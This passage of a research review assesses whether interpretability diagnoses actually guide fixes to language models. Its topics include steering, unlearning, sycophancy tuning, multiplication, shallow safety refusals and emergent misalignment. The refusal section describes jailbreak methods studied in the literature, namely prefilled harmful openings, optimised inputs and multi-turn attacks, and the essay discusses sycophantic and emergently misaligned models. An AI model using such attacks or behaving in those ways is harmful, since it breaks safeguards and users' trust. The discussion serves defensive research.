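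As a control, they applied the same procedure to 16 random sets of 16 heads. Steering the heads chosen by probes worked much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering the random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. Most readers would take this as good evidence that the chosen heads have a special role.

However, the comparison was unfair to the random heads because the probes and the steering vectors were computed from the same activations. If a head's probe can barely separate true from false answers, the difference between their average activations may be mostly noise, and the steering vector will be poor. The experiment therefore showed which heads get a good vector from this formula, but not which heads can make the model truthful.

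To give every location a fair chance, Wang and Veitch used training to search for the best edit at each one. The training objective raised the probability of true answers relative to false ones, up to a limit. The edit had this form:

new hidden state = original hidden state + (a · o)(W₁b₁ + … + W₃₂b₃₂)

Here, o contains the outputs of the layer's 32 heads, W₁ to W₃₂ are the weights that convert those outputs into a change in the hidden state, and b₁ to b₃₂ are steering vectors learned during training. The learned vector a makes the strength of the edit depend on the input. Setting b to zero for the unselected heads confines the edit to the selected ones.

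With these optimised edits, the 16 heads chosen by probes did about as well as fine-tuning that could change the attention output weights in every layer. But so did many random sets, including heads that had looked useless under the simple formula. Wang and Veitch then optimised a separate edit at each of 24 randomly drawn heads. Five matched the fine-tuned model, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If the sample is representative, about 210 of the model's 1,024 heads would work equally well (95% interval roughly 95 to 415).

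A successful edit shows that a location can influence a behaviour, but many locations may influence it. Optimised edits make this problem worse in one respect, because training can teach the model something new at almost any location. If researchers optimise the edit at the suspected location, they should also optimise it at the random locations used as controls.

The result doesn't show that all heads are equivalent. Nineteen of the 24 single heads failed to match fine-tuning, and the heads chosen by probes kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model only compares fixed answers. The edits also didn't test whether the original model needs the chosen heads to answer truthfully. Ablating those heads would test that more directly.

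### When a probe can read the answer but the model gets it wrong

Many steering methods are designed in the hope that a model already contains the right answer internally and that steering will help it use that answer. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 clinical cases, 144 of which doctors judged hazardous. The models had to identify cases that required action, such as an urgent call to a doctor. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general language model, detected 65 of the hazards (45%). Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, detected 51 (35%).

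A probe on layer 23 of Qwen separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen hazardous case higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 50% is chance.

Basu and colleagues describe the difference between the probe's 98% AUROC and Qwen's 45% detection rate as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. But these metrics measure different things. Accuracy gives a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96% of all cases correctly, and Qwen answered 70% correctly. Some of the remaining gap arises because the researchers searched Qwen's answers for key phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalent advice addressed to a care coordinator. A refined search raised Qwen's measured detection rate from 45% to 73%.

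They tried to correct the missed hazards in four ways:

- Concept steering set the 20 concepts in Steerling most closely associated with the hazard to chosen values.
- Feature steering used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a hidden state as a combination of many simpler features. It found 3,695 features associated with hazards in Qwen, and the researchers held the top 20 at the average level found in detected hazards.
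- A method they call activation patching added a vector at layer 22 of Qwen, pointing from the average hidden state for missed hazards to the average for detected ones. This is really steering, because every case receives the same vector.
- Truthfulness separator vector (TSV) steering added the same kind of vector at layer 23.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost | Random control: corrected, lost |
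|---|---|---|---|
| Concept steering, concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 of 85, 29 of 47 |
| Feature steering | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 of 79, 0 of 65 |
| "Patching", strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | None reported |
| "Patching", strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | None reported |
| TSV steering, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 of 79, 7 of 65 |
| TSV steering, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | Not completed |

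The concept steering figures cover only the cases a doctor wrote for the study. The setting in the table switched off the hazard concepts. If Steerling relied on those concepts to recognise danger, switching them off should have made it miss hazards rather than catch them. Switching off random concepts corrected even more cases, so a general disturbance of the model better explains the corrections.

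Feature steering changed no outputs, even at double strength. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but an intervention that was too weak or never took effect would give the same result. Testing a vector already known to change Qwen's answers when applied at that layer would have been a useful check.

At strength 1, TSV steering did no better than a random direction. Some of the changes in both rows may not come from steering, because the baseline answers used random sampling and the steered ones did not. At strength 5, TSV steering had a net gain of 10 cases, while the random direction had a net loss of 6 (3 corrected and 9 lost), so the direction seems to matter when steering is strong enough. The random control at strength 10 exceeded the study's computing budget.

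Even the best result, 19 corrections out of 79, probably overstates the vector's benefit. The researchers calculated the vector from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, and the counts leave out the 256 benign cases, some of which the vector may have turned into false alarms.

### Why readable information may go unused

A simplified model shows how a probe can succeed while steering fails. Suppose that the probe reads the hidden state h along a direction w, and that the model's answer depends on a different direction u. Adding αw to the hidden state changes the answer's score by:

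u · (h + αw) − u · h = α(u · w)

If the two directions are perpendicular, u · w is 0 and the answer stays the same, however large α is. The probe's reading still changes a great deal, because the researchers changed the quantity it measures. Real models have further layers that don't act in this linear way, but changing the activations along a direction that a probe can read may also have no effect on their answers.

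Basu and colleagues also trained the probe on labelled examples of hazards, so it could learn to combine clues that Qwen never combines when writing an answer. The probe's AUROC was already 96.4% at the earliest layer, where the model has done very little processing, so much of the information it needed may have been in the words of the message.

Some of the probe's success may also come from differences in writing style between the two halves of the dataset. A doctor wrote the half that contains 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 benign cases came from real patient messages. A classifier that used only the source of a case would reach an AUROC of about 83%. The probe clearly did better than that, but testing it separately on each half would show how much writing style contributed.

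An accurate probe can still be useful if steering fails. Basu and colleagues suggest running it as a separate alarm that sends suspicious cases to a human. This doesn't require the language model to use the information the probe detects.

### Editing where the model looks up a fact

Some studies have found that choosing the right location does improve an edit. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that the usual tracing methods fail because they look for the largest effects on the output. In their account, a model recalls an athlete's sport in two stages. Certain MLPs look up the sport and add it to the hidden state, and other components later extract it and turn it into an answer. The usual methods tend to pick out the extraction stage. An edit there may stop the model from answering one question but leave the sport in the hidden state, where the model can still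 use it to answer a different question.

To find the lookup stage, Guo and colleagues trained probes to identify an athlete's sport from successive layers, then selected the layers where accuracy rose sharply. The layers with the highest accuracy may not be where the lookup happens, because the information remains readable long after the model has retrieved it. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in the selected layers to assign a false sport to 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they made the same change in components chosen by causal tracing, in an equally large random set of components, and in the whole model.

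They ran the experiment on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions about the edited athletes, a format not used to train the edits, editing the lookup layers beat the other methods by more than 40% in accuracy. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Probes could still identify the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of the models whose edits were guided by tracing.

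These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. The rewrite score is measured on the prompt used to make the edit, and on that prompt a strong enough edit at almost any layer can override the old fact. Editing the lookup layers has an advantage when the question is asked in a new form or later training restores the old mechanism. That advantage was much smaller when Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every athlete in one discipline. Their retraining test was informative for only one task, because in the others the facts came back too easily or not at all, whichever method was used.

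### Unlearning when the true location is known

When an edit at a diagnosed location fails in an ordinary model, it is hard to tell whether the diagnosis was wrong or location doesn't matter. This gets harder when the suspected location is smaller. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) uses patching to narrow the search to single modules, such as one projection in an attention block, and then uses gradients to select individual weights. The paper makes a causal claim only about the modules, because the second step involves no patching.

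Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, solved this problem by deciding in advance where the knowledge would go. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of groups of invented people. Training on each group could change only the 5% of eligible weights randomly chosen for that group. They then tried to make the models forget three groups and remember three others.

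Researchers scored each unlearning method by how well it concentrated its changes in the right weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which choose a location before editing, scored 0.500 to 0.501. SimNPO, which can change any weight, scored 0.512 to 0.516. OracleGrad, which was given the true location and made a simple gradient-based edit there, scored about 0.91.

OracleGrad also gave the best overall results. After unlearning email addresses, the 1-billion-parameter model still reproduced 1.6% of the target tokens with OracleGrad, 17.7% with SimNPO, 36.8% with MemFlex and 63.2% with AlphaEdit. In the larger model, SimNPO was also effective at unlearning, but it reduced the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 25 to 31 points. OracleGrad changed the score by −1.5 to +0.7 points.

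Boglioni and colleagues then trained the models briefly on other people's details and asked repeatedly for the forgotten ones. OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, and SimNPO was as resistant as OracleGrad for phone and driver's licence numbers. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers from the larger model, even though it scored at chance level for location. Knowing the true location helped in most settings, but a method could sometimes resist recovery without it.

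The comparison does not isolate the effect of location, because OracleGrad also uses a different training objective from its competitors. A cleaner control would apply the same objective to a random set of weights of equal size. Boglioni and colleagues cite earlier work by Lee and colleagues, who found no causal link between successful unlearning and the use of weights chosen by localisation methods. Boglioni and colleagues also concede that ordinary models may not store knowledge in such a confined way.

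Their design gave OracleGrad another advantage by placing the details to forget and the details to keep in different weights. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) studied how such separation affects unlearning. They trained six small language models on Wikipedia and directed what the models learned from biology articles into a small set of weights during a varying share of the training steps. A larger share produced a clearer separation between the models' representations of biology and of other subjects.

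Wybitul and colleagues then used three standard methods to remove the biology knowledge, without using any information about where it was. With two of the methods, the best-separated models lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the least separated one for the same amount of forgetting. With the third, the loss was only 1.3 times smaller, and the margins of error overlapped. The researchers acknowledge that the special training may also have changed other properties of the models. Still, their result suggests that knowing the correct location helps less when knowledge that should stay shares the same structure.

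### Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

Someone who wants to fix a failure can often rewrite the prompt or fine-tune the model without any diagnosis. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that research on the inner workings of models should be judged against these simpler options. They call such research actionable if it leads to useful decisions that people would not otherwise have made. They assess actionability by how precisely a study specifies an action and how well it demonstrates the action's benefits.

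Orgad and colleagues mainly object that researchers tend to compare interpretability methods only with each other. A new steering method can beat older ones and still work less well than adding a sentence to the prompt. They therefore ask whether a method beats prompting and fine-tuning, works in other settings, and leaves unrelated behaviour intact. They also ask whether the component it identifies explains the behaviour better than alternatives do.

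One objection is that basic science shouldn't have to justify itself by its practical value, because nobody can predict which discoveries will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues largely agree, and want the field to keep track of practical value without requiring it from every study. Other critics think safety is the only proper goal, since a better understanding of models could also speed up the development of dangerous ones. Orgad and colleagues reply that the standard should cover both safety and performance because it concerns what people can do with the results, but this doesn't really answer the worry about misuse.

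A third objection is that the goal may be unachievable. Orgad and colleagues admit that many lines of research have not decisively shown an advantage over simpler methods. They respond that the field is young and has already had some successes. For example, research on attention heads that continue repeated patterns influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer.

They also argue that practical applications are evidence that an explanation is true. Wang and Veitch's experiments are a problem for this argument, because an optimised edit at a random head can be very useful without being evidence of where the model represents truthfulness. The required comparison between a component and its alternatives would reveal this error if the alternatives also received the best available edit.

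Steering has a mixed record against simpler methods. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often did better than interpretability methods. In Wang and Veitch's experiment, fine-tuning also gave a far better combination of truthfulness and informativeness than the original steering formula.

Steering has since improved. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats a prompt as a kind of steering and trains a simpler intervention to imitate its effect on the activations. The method varies the strength of the steering vector from token to token, whereas ordinary steering keeps it constant. It compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on tasks where the model had to adopt a persona. Prompting remained better on IFEval, which tests whether models follow more complex instructions that a single direction could not represent.

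A fair comparison also has to match the size of the interventions and the amount of data they use. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compares two steering methods with two fine-tuning methods on 11 tasks, and restricts all four to equally simple changes applied at every token. But the steering methods use an additional dataset to find their vectors, so the amount of data is not equal. Each task has 50 test prompts. If a method succeeds on about half of them, the 95% margin of error is ±14 percentage points, which is too wide to detect a modest advantage on a single task.

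## Targeted fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning changes whichever weights reduce the error on the training examples, so it can fix a failure without anyone knowing the cause. Targeted fine-tuning uses a diagnosis to restrict what training changes in the model or to push the model towards a particular computation. But the training examples usually contain the right answers, so the model will probably improve even if the diagnosis is wrong. Each targeting method therefore needs its own control.

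| How the diagnosis guides training | Matching control |
|---|---|
| Examples chosen to exercise the faulty computation | Equally many examples in the same format, without the diagnosed feature |
| An added loss term that rewards a missing computation | A term of the same form and strength for an irrelevant quantity |
| Updates limited to the diagnosed components | The same training on equally many random components |
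| A direction removed from the activations during training | A random direction removed in the same way |

All four also need a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data for the same number of steps.

### Training only the diagnosed components

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran the random-component control in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, a study of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of the truth. They asked a model a question, expressed doubt about its reply, and then asked for a final answer. Llama-2-13B changed 81.1% of its correct answers.

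Chen and colleagues looked for the cause with path patching, a form of activation patching that measures a component's effect along chosen routes through the network. About 4% of the attention heads had a noticeable direct effect on whether the model apologised. Switching these heads off one after another reduced the rate of apologies from 100% to 18%. They then fine-tuned only the 64 heads with the largest effects, a method they call pinpoint tuning. As a control, they gave five random sets of 64 heads the same training.

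Before training, the model kept 18.9% of its correct answers when challenged. Pinpoint tuning raised this to 86.7%, and tuning randomly chosen attention heads raised it to 74.1% on average, about 81% of the improvement from pinpoint tuning. The 12.7-point gap is still evidence that the choice of heads mattered, because the standard deviation among the random sets was only 4.7 points.

The advantage is much smaller in final accuracy. After the challenge, the model with the diagnosed heads tuned was right 47.6% of the time, compared with 45.9% for the random sets (standard deviation 1.4 points). It kept more of its correct answers but started with fewer (47.0% against 49.5%).

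Pinpoint tuning also did less damage to other abilities than fine-tuning all the weights. The model's score on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K rose from 33.9% to 35.5% with pinpoint tuning but fell to 25.3% with full fine-tuning. The comparison is uneven, since full fine-tuning ran for 120 steps and pinpoint tuning for 240. The result is also weak evidence that the diagnosis helped, because LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of the original weights, reached 37.9% without using the diagnosed heads. Not every small update protects other abilities, however, as the score was only 26.9% when the researchers kept a random 1.3% of the changes from full fine-tuning and scaled them up to compensate.

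To test the mechanism claim, Chen and colleagues repeated the path patching after training. The five most influential heads had lost much of their effect, with one falling from 3.77% to 0.64%. Repeating the measurement after tuning random heads would show whether this drop is specific to pinpoint tuning or follows from any training that stops the apologies.

The improvement hardly carried over to survey questions where a sycophantic model sides with the user's stated opinion. Agreement with the user fell from 83.5% to 81.3% with pinpoint tuning and to 80.7% with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning could change every component and did only slightly better, so the weak transfer is more likely due to the narrow training examples than to a poor choice of heads.

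Later work also found no clear advantage for pinpoint tuning. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) rewarded a model for answers that were more common among its sampled replies than the model had predicted in those replies. This reduced how often the model changed its answer under pressure from 23% to 4%, without a diagnosis or a set of correct answers. The results were similar to those of pinpoint tuning and ordinary fine-tuning on synthetic examples, but the method needed considerably more computing power.

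### Multiplication and the running sum

Limiting the updates makes sense when a component does something harmful, but if a computation is missing, training has to create it. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied a missing computation in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* They trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. It got about 81% of the individual digits right but under 1% of the complete answers. A model with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

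In long multiplication, each digit of the answer depends on several products of digits and on a carry. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and call the digits of the two factors aᵢ and bⱼ. The running sum at position k is:

running sum k = (sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from position k − 1

The last digit of the running sum is the answer digit, and the rest is the next carry. For 47 × 36, this gives:

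| Position | Products | Carry in | Running sum | Answer digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 × 6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 7 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 45 | 4 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer, read from the bottom up, is 1692. With four-digit factors, the digit at position 3 depends directly on four products and, through the carry, on six more, so the model has to combine digits from many places in the input.

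To find out what the failing model lacked, Bai and colleagues compared it with a model of the same size that solved every test problem. They had trained the second model with implicit chain of thought, a method that starts with examples containing the written working and removes a little more of it at each stage until only the question and answer remain.

When the researchers changed single digits of the input, the successful model's scores for the middle digits of the answer changed as the arithmetic requires, while the failing model's scores did not reflect some of these dependencies. A probe could also recover the running sum much more accurately from the successful model. In that model, first-layer heads attended to pairs of digits and stored information about their products at intermediate positions, and second-layer heads retrieved it from there. Bai and colleagues call this pattern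 an attention tree. The failing model learned the digits at both ends of the answer but never those at positions 3 to 6.

Their diagnosis is that ordinary training gets stuck in a partial solution that lacks the dependencies between distant digits. To test it, they went back to ordinary training without written working and added a loss term. Two second-layer heads each received a small linear predictor, which had to produce the running sum at every position of the answer:

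total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of (predicted running sum − true running sum)²

Here λ sets the strength of the added term. With this change, the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy.

The repaired model also developed an attention tree, along with a head that attended to all the necessary digits at once. The tree is better evidence for the mechanism claim than the running sum would be, because the added loss trained the model to produce the running sum but did not specify where the heads should attend. Still, an attention pattern shows only where information could have come from, so ablating the tree would test whether the answers depend on it.

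The attribution claim is weaker. For each problem, the added loss supplied eight correct intermediate results that ordinary training did not, so it may have worked simply by dividing a hard problem into easier ones. A useful control would train the same heads to predict the sum of all eight input digits, which also requires information from distant positions but helps little with multiplication. If the model then learned to multiply, the likely reason would be practice at combining distant digits; otherwise, the content of the running sum would matter.

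### Is the layout of the digits to blame?

Wei (March 2026) proposes a rival diagnosis in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*. Wei argues that multiplication does not inherently require dependencies between distant digits, and that these dependencies arise because researchers write the digits in a line and give them to a transformer.

Wei laid out the multiplication of two binary numbers on a grid, where the cell in row i and column j contains the product aᵢbⱼ. All products that belong to the same digit of the answer then lie on one diagonal. At each step, the numbers move one cell along their diagonals towards the first column, where carries pass from each row to the next. Every step involves only neighbouring cells. A 321-parameter neural cellular automaton, a small network that repeatedly applies one rule to every cell, learned this procedure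 from numbers of 2 to 6 bits. It then multiplied all the tested numbers correctly, including some of 4,096 bits.

The layout can't be the whole explanation, because Wei also trained five other networks, three of them transformers, on the same grid. All five learned to predict a single step perfectly, but failed on larger grids when they had to repeat the step many times. Wei argues that a layout and an architecture form "an indivisible whole". If so, the experiment can't show how much of the original difficulty came from the layout.

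The task is also easier because the grid contains all the products of digits from the start and the training examples gave its correct state after each step. The transformer that failed in Bai and colleagues' study had neither advantage. The study's repaired model and Wei's automaton both learned from correct intermediate results, which may explain much of their success.

The two diagnoses conflict less than they seem to. Wei accepts that a transformer reading digits in a line faces long-range dependencies, which is the case Bai and colleagues studied. The disagreement is about whether those dependencies are inherent to multiplication. Wei's automaton is strong evidence that they are not, since it multiplies using only local steps. Distant digits still affect each other, but their influence travels through the grid one cell at a time, which Wei does not count as a long-range dependency.

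The fix by Bai and colleagues shows that a transformer can learn four-digit multiplication with the digits in a line, so the one-dimensional layout is not an insurmountable obstacle at that length. Neither fix shows which factor caused the original failure. If a failure needs an awkward layout, a certain architecture and a lack of intermediate results all at once, changing any one of them will prevent it, and three research teams that each changed a different factor could each claim to have found the cause.

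Varying the three factors separately and testing the repaired transformer on longer numbers would both be more informative. A model that has learned only the four-digit case may fail on five digits. Wei reports results only for binary numbers and acknowledges that decimal carries may need a more elaborate encoding.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A model can also learn a useful computation but apply it in too few places. In 2024 this was the diagnosis that Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave for a weakness in the way language models refuse harmful requests. They argued that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. The probability of a harmful reply is a product:

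P(harmful reply) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

If training lowers the first factor to 0.001, harmful replies become very rare, even if the second factor remains at 0.9. The model then behaves well in ordinary tests, but a reply that starts badly is still very likely to become harmful.

Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained versions of Llama-2 and Gemma with their base models. On harmful text, the token probabilities differed far more at the first few positions than at later ones. Starting the base models' replies with the opening words of a refusal reproduced most of the effect of safety training, although these models had received none. The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama-2, depending on the wording, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma.

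They attribute this to training that never covers the later positions in a reply. People who write example replies don't begin with harmful text and then switch to a refusal, and a model that has learned to refuse immediately rarely produces a bad opening that it could learn to recover from.

Qi and colleagues supplied the missing examples by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful reply and a refusal. The model had to refuse immediately in half of the training cases, and after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful reply in the rest. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's usefulness. The table shows the share of tests that ended in a harmful reply.

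| Test | Before | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Reply already 5 tokens into harmful text | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply already 40 tokens into harmful text | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Inputs optimised to prevent a refusal, two test sets | 36.5%, 65.6% | 18.4%, 19.0% |
| Unusual settings for choosing tokens, two test sets | 54.9%, 84.3% | 11.3%, 1.0% |

The model became slightly less useful, with its win rate against a reference model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. Its token probabilities at later positions also moved further from those of the base model, as expected if the diagnosis is correct. This shift supports the proposed mechanism, although it was measured in the model's output and doesn't identify an internal computation.

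If refusals depend on the first few tokens, protecting those tokens during later training should preserve the refusals. Qi and colleagues tested this in a second experiment by adding a constraint that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values, with a much weaker constraint on the rest. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2 gave harmful replies in 88.9% of tests without the constraint and 4.6% with it.

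The table compares the recovery-trained model with the original, so part of the gain could come from extra refusal training. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) made a more closely controlled comparison in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*. They used a different method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer safe replies to harmful ones, with and without examples that begin with harmful text. Models trained without those examples were more vulnerable as the harmful opening grew longer, so the examples themselves seem to matter.

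### How far the protection reaches

Recovery training covered only the first 100 tokens, so longer harmful openings test whether it helps in cases it didn't cover. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested models whose replies already contained up to thousands of tokens of harmful text. At 500 tokens, a version of Gemma-2-9B with recovery training refused in 47.0% to 61.3% of cases on four test sets, while the original refused in at most 1.3%. The training therefore helped well beyond the depths it covered, but its protection was much weaker by then. These figures may be slightly low, because the researchers searched the next 50 tokens for typical refusal phrases, which could miss refusals worded differently.

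Zhao and colleagues found that recovery training helped much less when they changed the form of the test. In Llama-3-8B, it reduced the success rate of harmful openings from 54.7% to 7.1%. In conversations that approached a harmful request over several turns, the rate fell only from 52.1% to 51.1%. These conversations may exploit a different mechanism, in which case their success doesn't refute the original diagnosis. It is still evidence against the broader hope that greater depth would prevent unsafe replies in general.

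Zhao and colleagues' own method adds a second objective that lowers the probability of the harmful reply. The strongest version also gives more weight to tokens that matter for a refusal. It reduced the attack success rate to 3.4% for harmful openings and 44.7% for conversations, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 40.9% to 44.0%. An existing method that redirects the model's internal representations of harmful content did much better in the conversations, at 21.3%, but worse on harmful openings, at 33.8%, so one measure of depth evidently can't replace both kinds of test.

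In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose another reason why refusals are shallow. In their account, the training signal weakens at later positions, so safety training only partly changes the model's preferences there. They look for tokens that the base model still favours more than the safety-trained model does, and add a loss term that lowers the scores of the top 100 in harmful contexts. Most of these tokens are punctuation, formatting and common words.

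On Llama-2-7B, this reduced the success rate of harmful openings from 23.0% to 0.5%, compared with 0.8% for recovery training. The difference is too small to decide between the two explanations. Penalising 100 random tokens would be a useful control, especially since the selected ones have little to do with harm. The success of recovery training with only 256 examples also poses a problem for Bach and colleagues' explanation, because it suggests that the signal at later positions is strong enough when the examples contain something to learn there. Training on openings of 500 tokens would test this.

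Changing the order of training may help too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that safety training in stages suppressed harmful tokens more strongly than standard DPO. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression across three models rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The measurements stop at position 128, far short of the positions where the effect of recovery training faded.

Zhang and colleagues intervene without retraining the model. At intervals during a reply, they insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, which often prompts the model to refuse. A more reliable version applies a probe to the hidden state at that marker and stops the reply if the probe detects harm. It stopped nearly all harmful replies at depths of up to 2,500 tokens and raised few false alarms on ordinary tasks. The hidden state therefore still contains the information that a reply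 is harmful late in the text, even when the model keeps writing it. This suggests a more precise diagnosis, that the model often fails to act on that information late in a reply. The method leaves this fault in the model and compensates for it with surrounding software.

### Removing a direction during training

Sometimes fine-tuning itself causes the failure. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a language model fine-tuned on insecure code could become hostile or give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. The code alone therefore did not cause it, and a plausible diagnosis is that the model learned something about the kind of character who would write such code.

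Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, is designed to prevent a model from learning such an unwanted lesson. Researchers find a direction in the activations that represents the unwanted concept and remove it while the model trains on the original examples. If v is the direction, with length 1, each hidden state h becomes:

h − (h · v)v

For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Later layers receive 0 whatever the first number was, so training can't reduce the error by changing that number at that point.

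A simpler way to limit the damage is to stop training early. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models had, on average, completed 93% of their task learning before emergent misalignment appeared. Early stopping avoided 71% of cases while retaining at least 90% of task performance. According to the same paper, concept ablation fine-tuning offers a better balance between learning and safety, but researchers have to find suitable directions for each model.

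*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested a closely related method with a random control. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical replies after instructions that described the speaker as either reckless or careful, so differences in the hidden states reflected the described speaker. Nadaf used these differences to define a subspace, a small set of directions, before any harmful fine-tuning.

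Without intervention, fine-tuning made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. Removing the subspace throughout training reduced this to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions changed nothing. Adding the subspace to the original model's activations made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while a random vector of equal size had no such effect. These controls are good evidence that the results come from these particular directions rather than from a general disturbance.

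But the intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training examples, so it had no advantage over skipping the fine-tuning. Nadaf's experiment shows that the subspace was necessary for the misalignment, but not that a model can learn the narrow behaviour without becoming broadly misaligned. It also covers only one model.

*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports a better balance between reducing misalignment and learning the training data. It attributes some misalignment to the model representing the training questions and evaluation questions similarly. The researchers averaged the hidden states for the evaluation questions and subtracted a multiple of that average from the hidden states for the training questions at every layer. This substantially reduced misalignment in most settings. Averaged across models, the training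 loss fell from 3.99 to 1.32, about 88% of the reduction in ordinary fine-tuning, which reached 0.94. Some of the benefit may come from this slower learning, which could be tested by comparing the method with ordinary fine-tuning stopped early at the same loss.

A direction or feature can also be too narrow a target. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalizes changes in features associated with emergent misalignment. The penalty worked during one pass through the training data, but with longer training the misalignment gradually returned, even when the penalty was strong. The paper considers whether later layers had learned to bypass the penalty. Freezing those layers did not prevent the return, so they can't have been essential to it. One remaining explanation is that earlier layers learned to carry the same information through features or directions that the penalty didn't cover. In that case, the diagnosed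 features could have caused the original misalignment without being the only possible cause.

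## Changes to the architecture

Fine-tuning can teach a model to avoid a faulty computation, but the model may still be able to perform it. A change to the architecture can make that computation impossible. If the failure continues even then, the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete.

A success is harder to interpret because the retrained model often differs from the original in more than the diagnosed cause. It may have more weights, do more computation per token, or stay stable at a higher learning rate (the size of the steps in training). Each of these can improve a model even if the diagnosis is wrong.

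### Gated attention

Attention sinks take up weight that a head has no use for. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, gave heads another way to contribute little. If y is the content that a head has collected, x is the hidden state at the current position and W is a learned matrix, then:

gated output = y ⊙ σ(xW)

The function σ turns each entry of xW into a number between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. With y = (2, −4) and gate values of 0.05 and 0.5, the output is (0.1, −2). A head with nothing useful to add can close its gate instead of attending to the first token. This removes the supposed need for sinks, but they can still form because the attention weights still add up to 1. The design won a Best Paper award at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, and the production model Qwen3-Next uses it, according to *Gated Sparse Attention*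 (2026).

Qiu and colleagues trained versions of a 15-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens each. They also enlarged the ordinary model, for example by adding experts, to test whether extra weights alone would help. Experts are alternative MLPs, and the model uses a few of them for each token. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts new text, so lower is better.

| Model | Added parameters | Perplexity | Attention on first token |
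|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 6.026 | 46.7% |
| More attention heads | 201 million | 5.953 | Not reported |
| More experts | 400 million | 5.964 | Not reported |
| Full gate | 201 million | 5.761 | 4.8% |
| One gate value per head | 1.6 million | 5.792 | 7.3% |
| Gate shared by all heads | 201 million | 5.801 | 30.1% |

A gate with 1.6 million parameters outperformed both of the enlarged models, so extra capacity can't explain these results. The loss of sinks doesn't explain most of the improvement in perplexity either. The shared gate left a large sink but achieved 85% of the full gate's improvement. A gate confined to values between 0.5 and 1 left the sink almost intact, at 45.1%, and achieved nearly half of the improvement.

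Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to non-linearity. In ordinary attention, two matrices act in sequence on the copied content, which is equivalent to using a single matrix of limited flexibility. The gate sits between them and breaks this equivalence. Normalising each head's output at the same point, without a gate, lowered perplexity to 5.847.

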